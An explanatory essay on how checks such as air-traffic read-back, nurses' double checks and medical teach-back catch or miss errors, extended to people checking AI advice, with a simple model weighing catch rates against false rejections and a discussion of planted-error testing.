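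Most read-back errors that controllers miss do no harm. Chen and colleagues estimate that US airports have one runway incursion, meaning an aircraft, vehicle or person on a runway where they shouldn't be, for every 163,000 read-back errors that controllers fail to correct. But in August 2009 a small plane and a helicopter collided over the Hudson River, killing nine people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, investigators found that one of several probable causes was a controller's personal phone call, which distracted him from his duties, including correcting the pilot's read-back of a radio frequency.

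Controllers also make errors that no read-back would expose. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of runway incursions caused by controllers, in which read-back errors accounted for only 10.7% of the cases in a sample. Lennertz and colleagues describe reports of lost radio contact around Kansas City. Controllers had given the wrong frequency in 14% of cases, about as often as pilots had misunderstood, misdialled or forgotten the right one (13%). A pilot who correctly reads back a wrong frequency will still reach nobody, or the wrong controller.

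Software can now help controllers catch read-back errors. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (2023) cites a system that detected 81% of read-back errors in real recordings, while en route controllers detect up to 90%. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a read-back matches the instruction. In one case, a controller told a pilot to turn to heading 330, the pilot read back "30", and the model marked the read-back as incorrect. In another, the pilot used different words but included everything essential, and the model accepted the read-back.

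That is better than matching words mechanically, and software that doesn't tire could catch errors that a busy controller misses. But like the chatbots that quiz patients on their discharge instructions, the software treats the original message as correct. If the controller gave a wrong heading and the pilot repeated it accurately, the software would not flag it.

### The near-collision at Austin

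On 4 February 2023, a FedEx cargo plane coming in to land at Austin, Texas, nearly hit a Southwest Airlines passenger plane that was taking off from the same runway. The two aircraft were carrying 131 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Runway Incursion and Overflight* (2024), gives a timeline to the second.

At about 6:40 in the morning, the controller couldn't see the runway from the tower through dense freezing fog, and the airport had no equipment to show him where aircraft were on the ground. He had already cleared the FedEx flight to land when the Southwest crew called to say they were ready.

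| Time | On the radio | Where the aircraft were |
|---|---|---|
| 6:38:47 | Southwest's first officer says they are short of the runway and ready | Southwest is 550 feet from the line where aircraft wait to enter the runway; FedEx is 4.4 miles from the runway |
| 6:38:58 | The controller clears Southwest for take-off and mentions a FedEx plane three miles out | FedEx is 3.9 miles out |
| 6:39:13 | Southwest's first officer acknowledges the clearance | Southwest is still taxiing towards the runway |
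| 6:39:29 | FedEx's crew ask whether they are cleared to land; the controller says yes, and that a Boeing 737 will leave before they arrive | Southwest reached the waiting line three seconds earlier; FedEx is under 2.8 miles out |
| 6:40:10 | The controller asks whether Southwest is "on the roll"; the captain replies "rollin' now" | Southwest has been standing on the runway since 6:39:55, testing its engines; FedEx is 0.8 miles out |

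The controller assumed that the Southwest plane was already at the waiting line and would be gone before the FedEx plane arrived. The NTSB named the second assumption as the probable cause of the incident. Safety rules required at least two miles between the planes, but they were 1.5 miles apart when the Southwest plane stopped on the runway.

Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Boeing 737-79P (WL) N7827A, Saturday 4 February 2023* records that Southwest's first officer acknowledged the take-off clearance "with a correct readback". The controller had said what he meant, and the pilot had heard it correctly. In the terms used earlier, the controller had made a mistake, not a slip, so the read-back gave him nothing to correct.

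FedEx's crew had heard the take-off clearance on the shared frequency and were worried about where Southwest was. They then asked the controller to confirm that they could land, which read-back doesn't require. He confirmed it, but he was relying on the same mistaken belief about the runway as before. The crew learned that he hadn't changed his mind, but nothing new about whether the runway would be clear.

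The controller's assumption about where aircraft waited had been wrong for most of that morning's departures, but he couldn't see this through the fog. Investigators had position data for nine earlier departures. Two of those aircraft were at the line when their crews asked to take off, and the other seven were 200 to 1,000 feet short of it. The FedEx flight was the first arrival due that day, so no landing aircraft had depended on a prompt departure until then.

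FedEx's first officer was supposed to be watching the instruments, but he looked outside because he was worried about the Southwest plane. At a height of about 150 feet, he saw a light on the other plane, then its outline. He called for the captain, who had seen only fog, to abandon the landing. The FedEx plane sank to 31 feet before it began to climb, and passed over the Southwest plane as the latter accelerated down the runway. At their closest, the two aircraft were 150 to 170 feet apart, less than the length of the FedEx plane. The NTSB credited the two FedEx pilots' quick reactions with avoiding a potential collision.

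Repeating and confirming the controller's messages had passed his error to both crews. The FedEx first officer discovered it by looking at the runway, a check that didn't depend on the controller. The radio still helped, because what the FedEx crew overheard gave the first officer a reason to look. But a pilot's glimpse of a light through fog, seconds before touchdown, is a poor safeguard.

The NTSB therefore recommended equipment that would show controllers where aircraft are on the ground, and repeated its call for systems that would warn pilots directly of traffic on the runway. It also wanted controllers to ask pilots for accurate positions when they can't see the aircraft. This still relies on talking, but the controller is asking for a fact that he or she doesn't have. The Southwest crew could have supplied another by saying that they planned to stop on the runway and test their engines.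 They weren't required to, but the NTSB listed their silence as a contributing factor.

### Double checks of medicines

When a nurse prepares a risky drug, hospitals try to arrange an independent double check. A second nurse works out the dose from the original order, without first hearing the colleague's answer, and compares it with the prepared dose.

Suppose the order is for 5 mg and each millilitre of the drug contains 10 mg, so the right volume is 0.5 ml. The first nurse divides the wrong way round and draws up 2 ml, four times the dose. If she shows a colleague the syringe and asks, "Two millilitres, yes?", the colleague may simply agree. A colleague who does the sum before seeing the syringe will probably get 0.5 ml, and the two of them will have to find out why they disagree. (People who see an AI's answer before they have judged a case for themselves are in much the same position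 as the first colleague.)

The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes an observational study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. Because so few checks were independent, the study provides little evidence of how well independent checks work.

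The wider evidence has the same gap. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the comparative studies in that review either didn't define independent checking or didn't investigate whether staff followed it.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that staff made while ordering or preparing drugs and could still have caught at the double check. The researchers hadn't planted these errors, which arose as the teams worked under pressure. Staff caught none of them before the drug reached the simulated patient, even though the nurses' check had covered the step that was wrong in 14 cases.

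In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, researchers planted errors for staff to find. Only 55% of participants noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form, and 60% noticed that the name on the patient's wristband didn't match the record. Participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. The most common was the dose check, which 48% completed. The results compare nurses and healthcare assistants with doctors, but don't separate second checkers who worked alone from those who had seen the first answer.

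None of these studies planted wrong doses and compared the two kinds of second checker. Such a trial would show how much independence adds to the catch rate. The argument for independence is still good, because two people working separately are less likely to make the same error than two people starting from the same answer.

But a second nurse who works independently of the first still relies on the doctor's order. If the doctor orders 10 mg for a patient who should get 5 mg because of poor kidney function, the two nurses can separately calculate the same volume and both correctly follow a wrong order. To catch that error, one of them would have to check the order against the patient's blood results.

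## When restating advice exposes a mistake in it

Teach-back and read-back test whether the recipient heard and understood a message, but restating it sometimes also reveals that it was wrong. The adviser may notice their own slip when the recipient repeats it, the recipient may know something the adviser doesn't, or the recipient may try to explain the advice and find that it doesn't make sense. How many errors the two people catch this way depends mostly on what they already knew.

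### The adviser hears the slip

A doctor who means 5 mg but says "10 mg" may notice the slip when the patient repeats it, but a doctor who mistakenly believes 10 mg is right will not notice the mistake.

An AI adviser may miss its own slip even when the patient repeats it back. Suppose a patient's chart lists a dose of 5 mg, but the chatbot writes 10 mg and the patient repeats 10 mg. If the software compares the answer only with the chatbot's earlier message, it will mark the answer correct. To catch the slip, it would have to check the chart. A computer can do that more easily than a doctor in a corridor can, but somebody has to build in the step.

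### The recipient knows something the adviser doesn't

AHRQ trains clinicians with a scripted conversation about Anna, a girl with an ear infection. In the first version, the clinician prescribes amoxicillin three times a day for 10 days, at breakfast, lunch and dinner, and asks whether Anna's mother has any questions, and she says no. In the second version, the clinician gives the same instructions but asks the mother to say in her own words what she needs to do at home. She repeats the schedule correctly, then adds that Anna is at school during the day and that the school doesn't like to give medicines. The clinician adjusts the dose so Anna takes it only at breakfast and dinner.

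The mother passed the comprehension check when she repeated the schedule, but what she said next changed the prescription. The clinician didn't know about the school, and describing what she would do at home presumably reminded the mother of it when "Do you have any questions?" had not. In its commentary on the script, AHRQ also credits her separately for showing that she understood the advice and then for identifying an obstacle to following it.

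The conversation is invented, so it shows that restating advice can expose a problem, but not how often it does. The problem was also one that a parent was likely to notice. Anna's mother probably wouldn't know whether the dose was right for Anna's weight, or whether the infection needed an antibiotic at all. A mother who remembers that penicillin once gave her daughter a rash may not realise that this matters, because she doesn't know that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin.

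Research on patients who read their doctors' notes gives a better idea of how much patients know that their doctors don't. In *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three US health systems that put appointment notes online. Of 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the past year, 4,830 (21%) said they had found a mistake, not counting spelling or typing errors. About 42% of these patients described the worst mistake they found as somewhat or very serious.

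Some of these errors could have done real harm. One patient found a tenfold error in an infusion dose, in a note that another doctor was using. Another found that their notes named the wrong eye for an upcoming operation. A pianist who had seen a doctor about hand pain read that they had reported none.

Patients didn't need medical training to catch errors like the last two, because they knew the facts better than anyone else. Such a note is like a read-back in reverse, in which the doctor writes down what the patient said and the patient checks it. One patient quoted in *What Patients Value About Reading Visit Notes* valued seeing "how well I am communicating my issues".

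Other patients found errors by comparing two documents, which took no private knowledge. One read in a summary that two lymph nodes had tested positive, but the detailed pathology report listed three. The doctor had read only the summary, and the patient said the correction changed the treatment plan.

Patients with more knowledge to check the notes against were more likely to report a mistake. Among those who worked in health care, 31% reported one, compared with 19% of those who didn't. The figure was 26% for people with a master's or doctoral degree and 12% for those with a high school education or less. Knowledge probably explains part of these differences, though educated people may also be more willing to say that a doctor is wrong.

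Bell and colleagues did not check the reported mistakes against the records, and only 22% of the patients they invited responded. Smaller surveys found lower rates: 79 of 445 patients (18%) in *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* and 26 of 210 (12%) in *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*. In a trial of a feedback tool, clinicians did review patients' reports and judged 64% to be definite or possible safety concerns, according to OpenNotes, a movement that encourages clinicians to share their notes. The record or the patient's care changed as a result in 57% of cases. But most patients who read their notes sent no feedback, according to AHRQ PSNet's *A patient feedback reporting tool for OpenNotes*.

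None of these surveys can measure what share of errors patients caught, because nobody knows how many errors the notes contained. Bell and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that at least half of electronic health records may contain an error, so the readers probably missed many. The surveys show that patients know things that could correct their doctors, but because the patients didn't have to restate their notes, the surveys don't show that restating advice brings out this knowledge.

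A patient who finds an error still has to persuade somebody to fix it. One patient wrote to Bell and colleagues of having "repeatedly attempted to fix this, STILL wrong". Teach-back has the same weakness, because when the patient's version differs from the doctor's, the doctor decides who made the error.

### Explaining exposes a gap or a contradiction

Psychologists use the term self-explanation for explaining material to oneself while learning it. Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain a text to themselves and found that they understood it better. The researchers argue that explaining helps people fit new information into what they already know. VanLehn, Jones and Chi (1992), in *A Model of the Self-Explanation Effect*, describe studies of students learning physics and programming from worked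 examples, in which those who explained the examples to themselves learned more and judged their own understanding more accurately.

People need help judging how well they understand something. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate their understanding of how things work, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. They overestimated this kind of understanding more than their knowledge of facts, stories or procedures.

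In teach-back, a patient might repeat an instruction such as "one pill with breakfast and one with dinner." This is a procedure, so patients should be fairly good at judging whether they know it. If the doctor asked why the dose was 10 mg and not 5, many patients would discover they didn't know. The usual teach-back questions don't cover the reasons for the advice, where people are likely to be most overconfident.

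AI explanations may make people more overconfident about how well they understand a subject. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding of a subject just after someone explains it to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

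But people can find a gap in their understanding without finding an error in the advice. A patient who can't explain the dose will usually assume, reasonably, that the doctor can. Explaining is more likely to expose an error if the patient runs into a contradiction. Suppose a leaflet says to take a medicine "twice a day, every eight hours". A patient who only recites the instruction may notice nothing, but one who works out the times gets three doses, at 7 am, 3 pm and 11 pm, and knows to ask which part is wrong. Some patients in Bell and colleagues' survey found errors of this kind, where a dose was correct in one part of a note and incorrect in another.

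Restating wrong advice will not expose the mistake if the advice is consistent. Suppose a patient says, "My blood pressure is high, this drug lowers it, and I take 10 mg twice a day." That is a good explanation of the prescription, but the dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. If the doctor believes the dose is right and the patient has never heard of a kidney problem, none of the three ways of catching an error will work, because the doctor hears the dose they intended, the patient has nothing to add, and the explanation contains no contradiction. People who ask an AI about a subject they don't know are often in the same position.

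### Explaining back to an AI

Two experiments published in 2026 studied people who explained their thinking to an AI. Neither measured whether they caught the AI's errors.

Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, randomly assigned 85 people, mostly students, to a standard chatbot or one of three designed to make them think harder. One of the three used what the researchers call "future-self explanations", which work much like teach-back. After giving an answer, it asked users to explain what they had understood, commented on the explanation and decided whether to ask again. Participants used their chatbot to learn an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins. After each task they rated their own understanding and answered a test question, which a researcher graded.

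| Learning the concept | Own rating of understanding (out of 5) | Graded understanding (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 4.65 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot that asked for explanations | 4.32 | 2.36 |

People who explained the concept back were less sure of themselves but scored somewhat higher, which is consistent with research on self-explanation. With about 20 people in each group, the difference in scores could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The chatbot that asked for explanations also gave shorter answers and offered quizzes and summaries, so the explaining may not have caused the whole difference. On the puzzle, the group that used a different chatbot, which guided them step by step, did best.

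The researchers planted no errors in the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot itself judged the explanations. One participant described checking their understanding: "I scrolled a bit up to see the actual answer". This is a sensible way to check whether one has understood the answer, but it can't show that the answer is wrong.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied how people talked to an AI while solving puzzles from the board games Connect Four and Othello. Participants solved one puzzle with an assistant available, then one or two similar puzzles alone. Among the 111 people who had the assistant in the Othello study, those who thought aloud more often, for example by proposing a move and giving a reason, played better alone (correlation +0.36). Those who asked for the answer more often played worse alone (−0.22),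 although they had done better while they had the assistant (+0.38).

When players thought aloud, the assistant could correct their reasoning. One player wrote that their planned move wouldn't let White take a certain corner. The assistant pointed out that White could take it along a diagonal, and the player replied that they hadn't realised diagonals counted. The study wasn't designed to measure whether players caught the assistant's mistakes, because the researchers gave the assistant the best next move each time to keep its advice correct. They also let players talk as they liked, so those who thought aloud may have been paying closer attention to the board anyway.

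Learning more from an AI could still help people catch its errors later. Someone who understands Othello is better able to question a bad move.

### Whether people can check what they don't understand

Some writers go further and argue that people can't check advice at all unless they understand the subject. John Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, applies this argument to alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people want. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert spends a minute explaining that nobody can do this, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

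A client this ignorant may misread what the expert tells them. They may also choose a bad expert, because telling good experts from bad ones takes some expertise. Worst of all, in Wentworth's view, they may never notice that anything has gone wrong, and so can't fix it. A comprehension check would help with the misreading, since the expert could hear "this is possible" and correct it, but not with a bad expert, whose advice the client might restate perfectly.

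Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar argument about people responsible for an AI's work. They propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the least understanding a person needs to oversee an AI in more than name. A person who meets it can test whether an output is right and not just plausible, rebuild the reasoning when the system fails, and recognise when to stop and call for help. They also argue that relying on AI erodes this understanding, and that oversight tends to collapse suddenly because nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they don't measure where the threshold lies or how suddenly oversight collapses.

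One reviewer of Wentworth's post objected that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it, so a client who couldn't have done the work may still be able to judge it. The patients who corrected their notes partly support this objection. The one who noticed the wrong eye in their notes needed only to understand that statement and know which eye needed the operation, not to understand eye surgery. Computers can even verify mathematical proofs that no person has understood.

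To check a claim, a person needs to know what it means and have an independent way to test it. They need to understand how the adviser reached it only if they have no other way to test it. Wentworth's argument is strongest in such cases, and he thinks alignment research is one of them. He expected that by the time people had an AI much smarter than themselves to test their ideas on, it would probably be too late.

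Even where understanding is necessary, it may not be enough. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who found an AI's explanation helpful for understanding its answer were worse at spotting wrong answers. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a better result on questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who read the AI's explanations felt they understood the most and were best at recovering from its wrong answers, but they still recovered only 47.5% of the time. Both findings are about how well people felt they understood, and the experiment with zips and can openers suggests that this feeling is an unreliable guide to how well they actually understood.

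### Questions that would test the advice

A teach-back might catch more mistakes if the doctor also asked questions that the patient can't answer by repeating the message. The examples below use the patient whose kidneys are too weak for 10 mg twice a day.

| Question | What the answer might reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| "This dose is too high for people with weak kidneys. Has anyone ever told you that yours are?" | A warning from another doctor | A kidney problem that nobody has diagnosed |
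| "Does this differ from anything a pharmacist or another doctor has told you?" | That a pharmacist had said 5 mg | An error that every source shares |
| "Take me through tomorrow. When and where will you take each pill?" | A clash with school or work, or times that don't add up | A wrong dose that fits easily into the day |
| "What would you notice if this dose were too high for you?" | That the patient doesn't know which symptoms to report | Harm that comes without symptoms |

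The first question is a practical version of "What fact would make this advice wrong?" Most patients couldn't answer that because they don't know that kidneys matter, so the doctor has to tell them which fact to provide. People can also ask an AI what fact would make its advice wrong. If the answer includes weak kidneys, they can ask their clinic for their latest blood results, which don't depend on the AI. But a doctor or AI without the information that kidneys affect the dose won't mention them.

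These questions are untested as additions to teach-back. Lin and colleagues propose similar exercises for people who use AI at work, including prompts to look for contradictions, short "what if" questions, and practice on medical charts with planted errors. They also warn that people may learn to give stock answers. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientists become more aware of the limits of their explanations when they treat those explanations as claims that evidence could prove false. This supports asking what would make advice wrong, but it doesn't show that asking works.

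The nearest experimental evidence is a 2023 study by Danry and colleagues, which Eleftheriou and colleagues cite. People became better at spotting flaws in reasoning when an AI framed its explanations as questions. But the AI was helping them judge arguments, not its own advice.

A trial of teach-back that plants errors in the advice could test these questions by asking some participants one of them. It would also need to include correct advice, because patients who have just thought about how a dose could be wrong might refuse a correct one.

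## What each check is worth, in numbers

To judge whether a check is worth having, one has to weigh the errors it prevents against the errors it causes. A small model does this with four numbers:

- *e* is the chance that the advice is wrong.
- *m* is the chance that the recipient misunderstands it.
- *k* is the catch rate, the share of wrong advice that the recipient rejects or corrects.
- *r* is the false rejection rate, the share of right advice that the recipient rejects.

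A recipient who has understood the advice can end up acting rightly in two ways. Either the advice is right and they accept it, which has a chance of (1 − e)(1 − r), or it is wrong and they catch it, which has a chance of ek. Multiplying the sum by the chance that they understood gives:

chance of a right action = (1 − m) × [(1 − e)(1 − r) + ek]

The model assumes that misunderstood advice always leads to a wrong action, although a confused patient sometimes takes the right dose by luck. It also assumes that people who reject correct advice act wrongly, that people who catch an error then act correctly, and that teach-back reduces misunderstanding but never catches wrong advice.

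Suppose 10% of advice is wrong (e = 0.10) and people misunderstand 30% of all advice (m = 0.30). Teach-back cuts misunderstanding to 5% (m = 0.05). A correctness check catches 60% of wrong advice (k = 0.60) but also leads people to reject 5% of right advice (r = 0.05).

| Out of 1,000 people | No check | Correctness check only | Teach-back only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act rightly | 630 | 640 | 855 | 869 |
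| Misunderstand the advice | 300 | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Follow wrong advice | 70 | 28 | 95 | 38 |
| Reject right advice | 0 | 32 | 0 | 43 |

Teach-back does by far the most good here, raising the chance of a right action from 0.63 to 0.855. But it also raises the chance of faithfully following wrong advice from 0.07 to 0.095, because out of every 1,000 people, 25 who would have misunderstood wrong advice now understand it and act on it.

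Adding the correctness check saves 57 of those 95 people, but another 43 now refuse advice that was right, so the net gain is only 14 people in 1,000. That figure is right if the 43 skip the medicine. If they telephone a pharmacist who confirms the dose, most of them will take it after all, and the gain approaches 57. A check therefore does much less harm if it sends people to a second source than if it leaves them to refuse.

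### When a correctness check does more good than harm

Among people who understood the advice, a correctness check turns a share ek of wrong actions into right ones and a share (1 − e)r of right actions into wrong ones. It helps if the first is larger, which means:

k/r > (1 − e)/e

Whether a correctness check helps or harms doesn't depend on the misunderstanding rate, so teach-back can make the check's effect larger but can't turn a harmful check into a helpful one. For the check to help, the catch rate must be more than 9 times the false rejection rate when one piece of advice in ten is wrong, and more than 99 times when one in a hundred is wrong.

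The check in the example has a ratio of 12, so it helps on balance when the adviser's error rate is 10% but does harm when it is 1%. At 1%, 1,000 pieces of advice contain 10 errors. The check catches 6 of them but also rejects about 50 of the 990 pieces that were right. A check is less likely to help with a better adviser because there are fewer errors to catch and more right advice to reject by mistake. At a 1% error rate, even a person who caught every error would do harm on balance if they rejected more than about 1% of the right advice.

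People given good AI advice can still do worse than the AI alone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with the help of an AI model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the better of two models scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its judgments scored 0.76. The worse model scored 0.54 alone, and people who saw its judgments scored 0.57, which was not reliably better.

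A better adviser may also lower the catch rate itself, because people look less carefully. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, with software recommending one. The software was right in either 65% or 90% of missions. Overall, its reliability made no clear difference to how often people rejected wrong recommendations. But among those who could see how the software calculated its scores, the rate fell from 76% with the worse software to 65% with the better, presumably because they looked less at the information they needed to find the errors.

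So far the model has treated all wrong actions as equally bad. If following wrong advice does C times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the check reduces total harm when:

k/r > (1 − e)/(e × C)

Medical statisticians infer the relative harm of two errors from people's choices. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. At 20% the odds are four to one against cancer, so he must regard a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, according to *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, someone who would accept treatment only at a risk of 5% or more regards an untreated disease as 19 times as bad as needless treatment.

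If following a wrong dose is 19 times worse than refusing a right one, the required ratio at a 1% error rate falls from 99 to about 5, and the check in the example becomes worth having. But for a patient who will take nothing if they reject the advice, refusing a right dose may be twice as bad as following a slightly wrong one. C is then 0.5, and the required ratio at a 10% error rate rises from 9 to 18.

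Checking also takes time, which is another reason against checking a very good adviser. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and never rejects a right one. In its example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to repair, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. If a draft contains an error, a minute of checking therefore has roughly a one in five chance of finding it, and finding it saves 590 minutes. On average, that minute saves more time than it takes only if the chance of an error is above about 0.85%.

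In the model, a worker who knows the AI's error rate and checks for the best length of time will stop when 0.85% of drafts still contain an undetected error, whether the AI made errors in 2% of drafts or 20%. A more accurate AI therefore saves this worker time but does not make the finished work more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy, because more checking is then worth the time.

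The worker also has to know how good the AI is. Lijo tested the effect of misplaced confidence on an AI reviewer, which checked drafts containing nine figures each against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft. Wrong figures then got through in 22.5% of drafts, up from none. People may not reduce their checking as sharply, but anyone who relies on a belief about *e* to decide how much to check can make the same mistake.

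### Telling right advice from wrong

The catch rate and the false rejection rate tend to move together. Someone who becomes more suspicious of all advice will catch more errors but also reject more right answers, without getting better at telling them apart. Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure this suspicion separately from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI, and Berger and colleagues built on their work to model how people take AI advice.

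Berger and colleagues call the share of right advice that people follow the hit rate, and the share of wrong advice that they follow the false alarm rate. If one counts all advice, these are 1 − r and 1 − k. A person's discrimination ability, written d′, is how well they tell right advice from wrong. Their response bias is their general tendency to accept or reject advice, whatever its quality. In terms of *k* and *r*:

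d′ = z(k) − z(r)

response bias = ½ × [z(k) + z(r)]

Here, z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person who rejects wrong and right advice equally often has a d′ of 0. A positive bias means they lean towards rejecting advice, and a negative bias means they lean towards accepting it.

The check in the example has a d′ of about 1.9. The table shows what happens if the same person becomes more or less wary while d′ stays the same.

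| | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Ratio | Helps if the adviser's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less wary | 30% | 0.8% | 39 | 2.5% |
| As in the example | 60% | 5% | 12 | 7.7% |
| More wary | 80% | 14.5% | 5.5 | 15% |

If the adviser is wrong 10% of the time, a campaign urging people to be more sceptical could raise the catch rate from 60% to 80% and still do harm. With teach-back in place, the chance of a right action would fall from 0.869 to about 0.81, below the 0.855 with teach-back alone. If the adviser is wrong only 1% of the time, the person should reject advice only on very strong evidence. At this level of ability, they could catch at most about 13% of errors before the false rejections outweighed the gain. To catch more without doing net harm, they would need a higher d′, which a blood test or a dosing table could provide.

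Accuracy alone doesn't show which of the two has changed. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people weigh hypotheses. People were about equally accurate with each, but those who received recommendations needed less evidence before deciding. Subject expertise did not prevent this shift.

Berger and colleagues count only cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's, so their rates differ from *k* and *r*. Across ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4 and a bias of about 0.6 towards rejecting advice, which means people mostly stuck to their first answer.

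The 80% rejection rate covers only wrong advice that differed from the person's own answer, so it leaves out errors that the person and the AI share. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, and people disagreed with it in a little over half of those. If people keep any answer that the AI agrees with, as Berger and colleagues assume, they catch about 45% of all wrong advice. The same calculation gives a false rejection rate of about 18%.

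The ratio is then 2.5, below the 3.3 needed when an adviser is wrong 23% of the time. On these averages, people would have done slightly better by accepting every answer, although the tasks varied widely. The model's assumptions fit these tasks well because each question had two possible answers, so rejecting the wrong one meant choosing the right one. They fit less well for a patient who has no idea what the dose should be, because that patient has no first answer to compare with the AI's.

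### Measuring the rates with planted errors

Researchers measure both rates by planting errors in some of the advice and leaving the rest correct, because ordinary records leave out errors nobody noticed.

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this method to test whether people could spot bad judgments by an AI that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters knew the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

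The raters disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's right scores. At that ratio of 4.4, their disagreements would be right more often than wrong only if the adviser was wrong more than about 19% of the time. The raters also caught more of the larger errors, disagreeing with 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A researcher can therefore make people look like good or bad checkers by planting larger or smaller errors. Dong and colleagues left out errors that raters couldn't have verified from the video, which is fair to the raters but means that the result applies only to errors that can be checked.

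People can also object to advice without acting on the objection. The raters revised their own scores about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct score (17%). Since they had already rated each video, they could reject the AI's score by keeping their own. A doctor who suspects a wrong dose has to change it, so a test in a clinic would need to record both what the doctor prescribed and whether they had doubts.

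Planted-error tests need more errors than one might expect. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new question raises the catch rate from 60% to 80%. They accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The usual approximation for the number of errors in each group is:

7.85 × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 80

If the adviser was wrong 2% of the time and the researchers relied on natural errors, they would need about 4,000 cases in each group to collect 80 errors, and someone would have to determine the correct answer for every case. If they planted the errors, they would need only 80 cases with wrong advice in each group, plus enough cases with correct advice to measure false rejections.

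Measuring how often people reject right answers also takes a large sample. If they reject 5 of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%. A catch rate of 60% could then be anywhere from about 5 to 37 times the false rejection rate, so we couldn't tell whether the check was worth having. Distinguishing a false rejection rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 430 right answers per group.

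These figures are based on the assumption that each judgment is independent. Twelve people judging the same 26 errors produce 312 judgments, but if one error is especially subtle, most of the twelve will miss it. Such a study provides less evidence about errors in general than one with 312 different errors would.

To compare individuals, researchers need to test each person on many errors. Airports have the most experience of this. Their X-ray software adds images of guns, knives and bombs to a small share of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer notices. An officer who reports one learns at once that it was planted, then examines the bag again without it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They needed about 100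 images per officer to separate better officers from worse ones with a reliability of 0.7, the minimum that test designers recommend. The number rose to 189 as officers improved and their scores bunched together near the top.

Buser and colleagues also compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who did well on the planted images were more likely to find the real items. But officers found the real items in only 79% of tests, a lower rate than for the planted images, perhaps because some planted images look artificial. The software also didn't record false alarms properly, because its count of rejected bags included many that officers had stopped for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid. The airport could therefore use the results to rank its officers, but couldn't have calculated *r* from them.

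### How planting errors changes the people being tested

A test in which half the advice is wrong gives enough errors quickly, but people notice that errors are common and become more suspicious. Psychologists have studied the effect in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people performed when targets were rare, appearing in 1% to 30% of images, with how they performed when targets appeared in about half.

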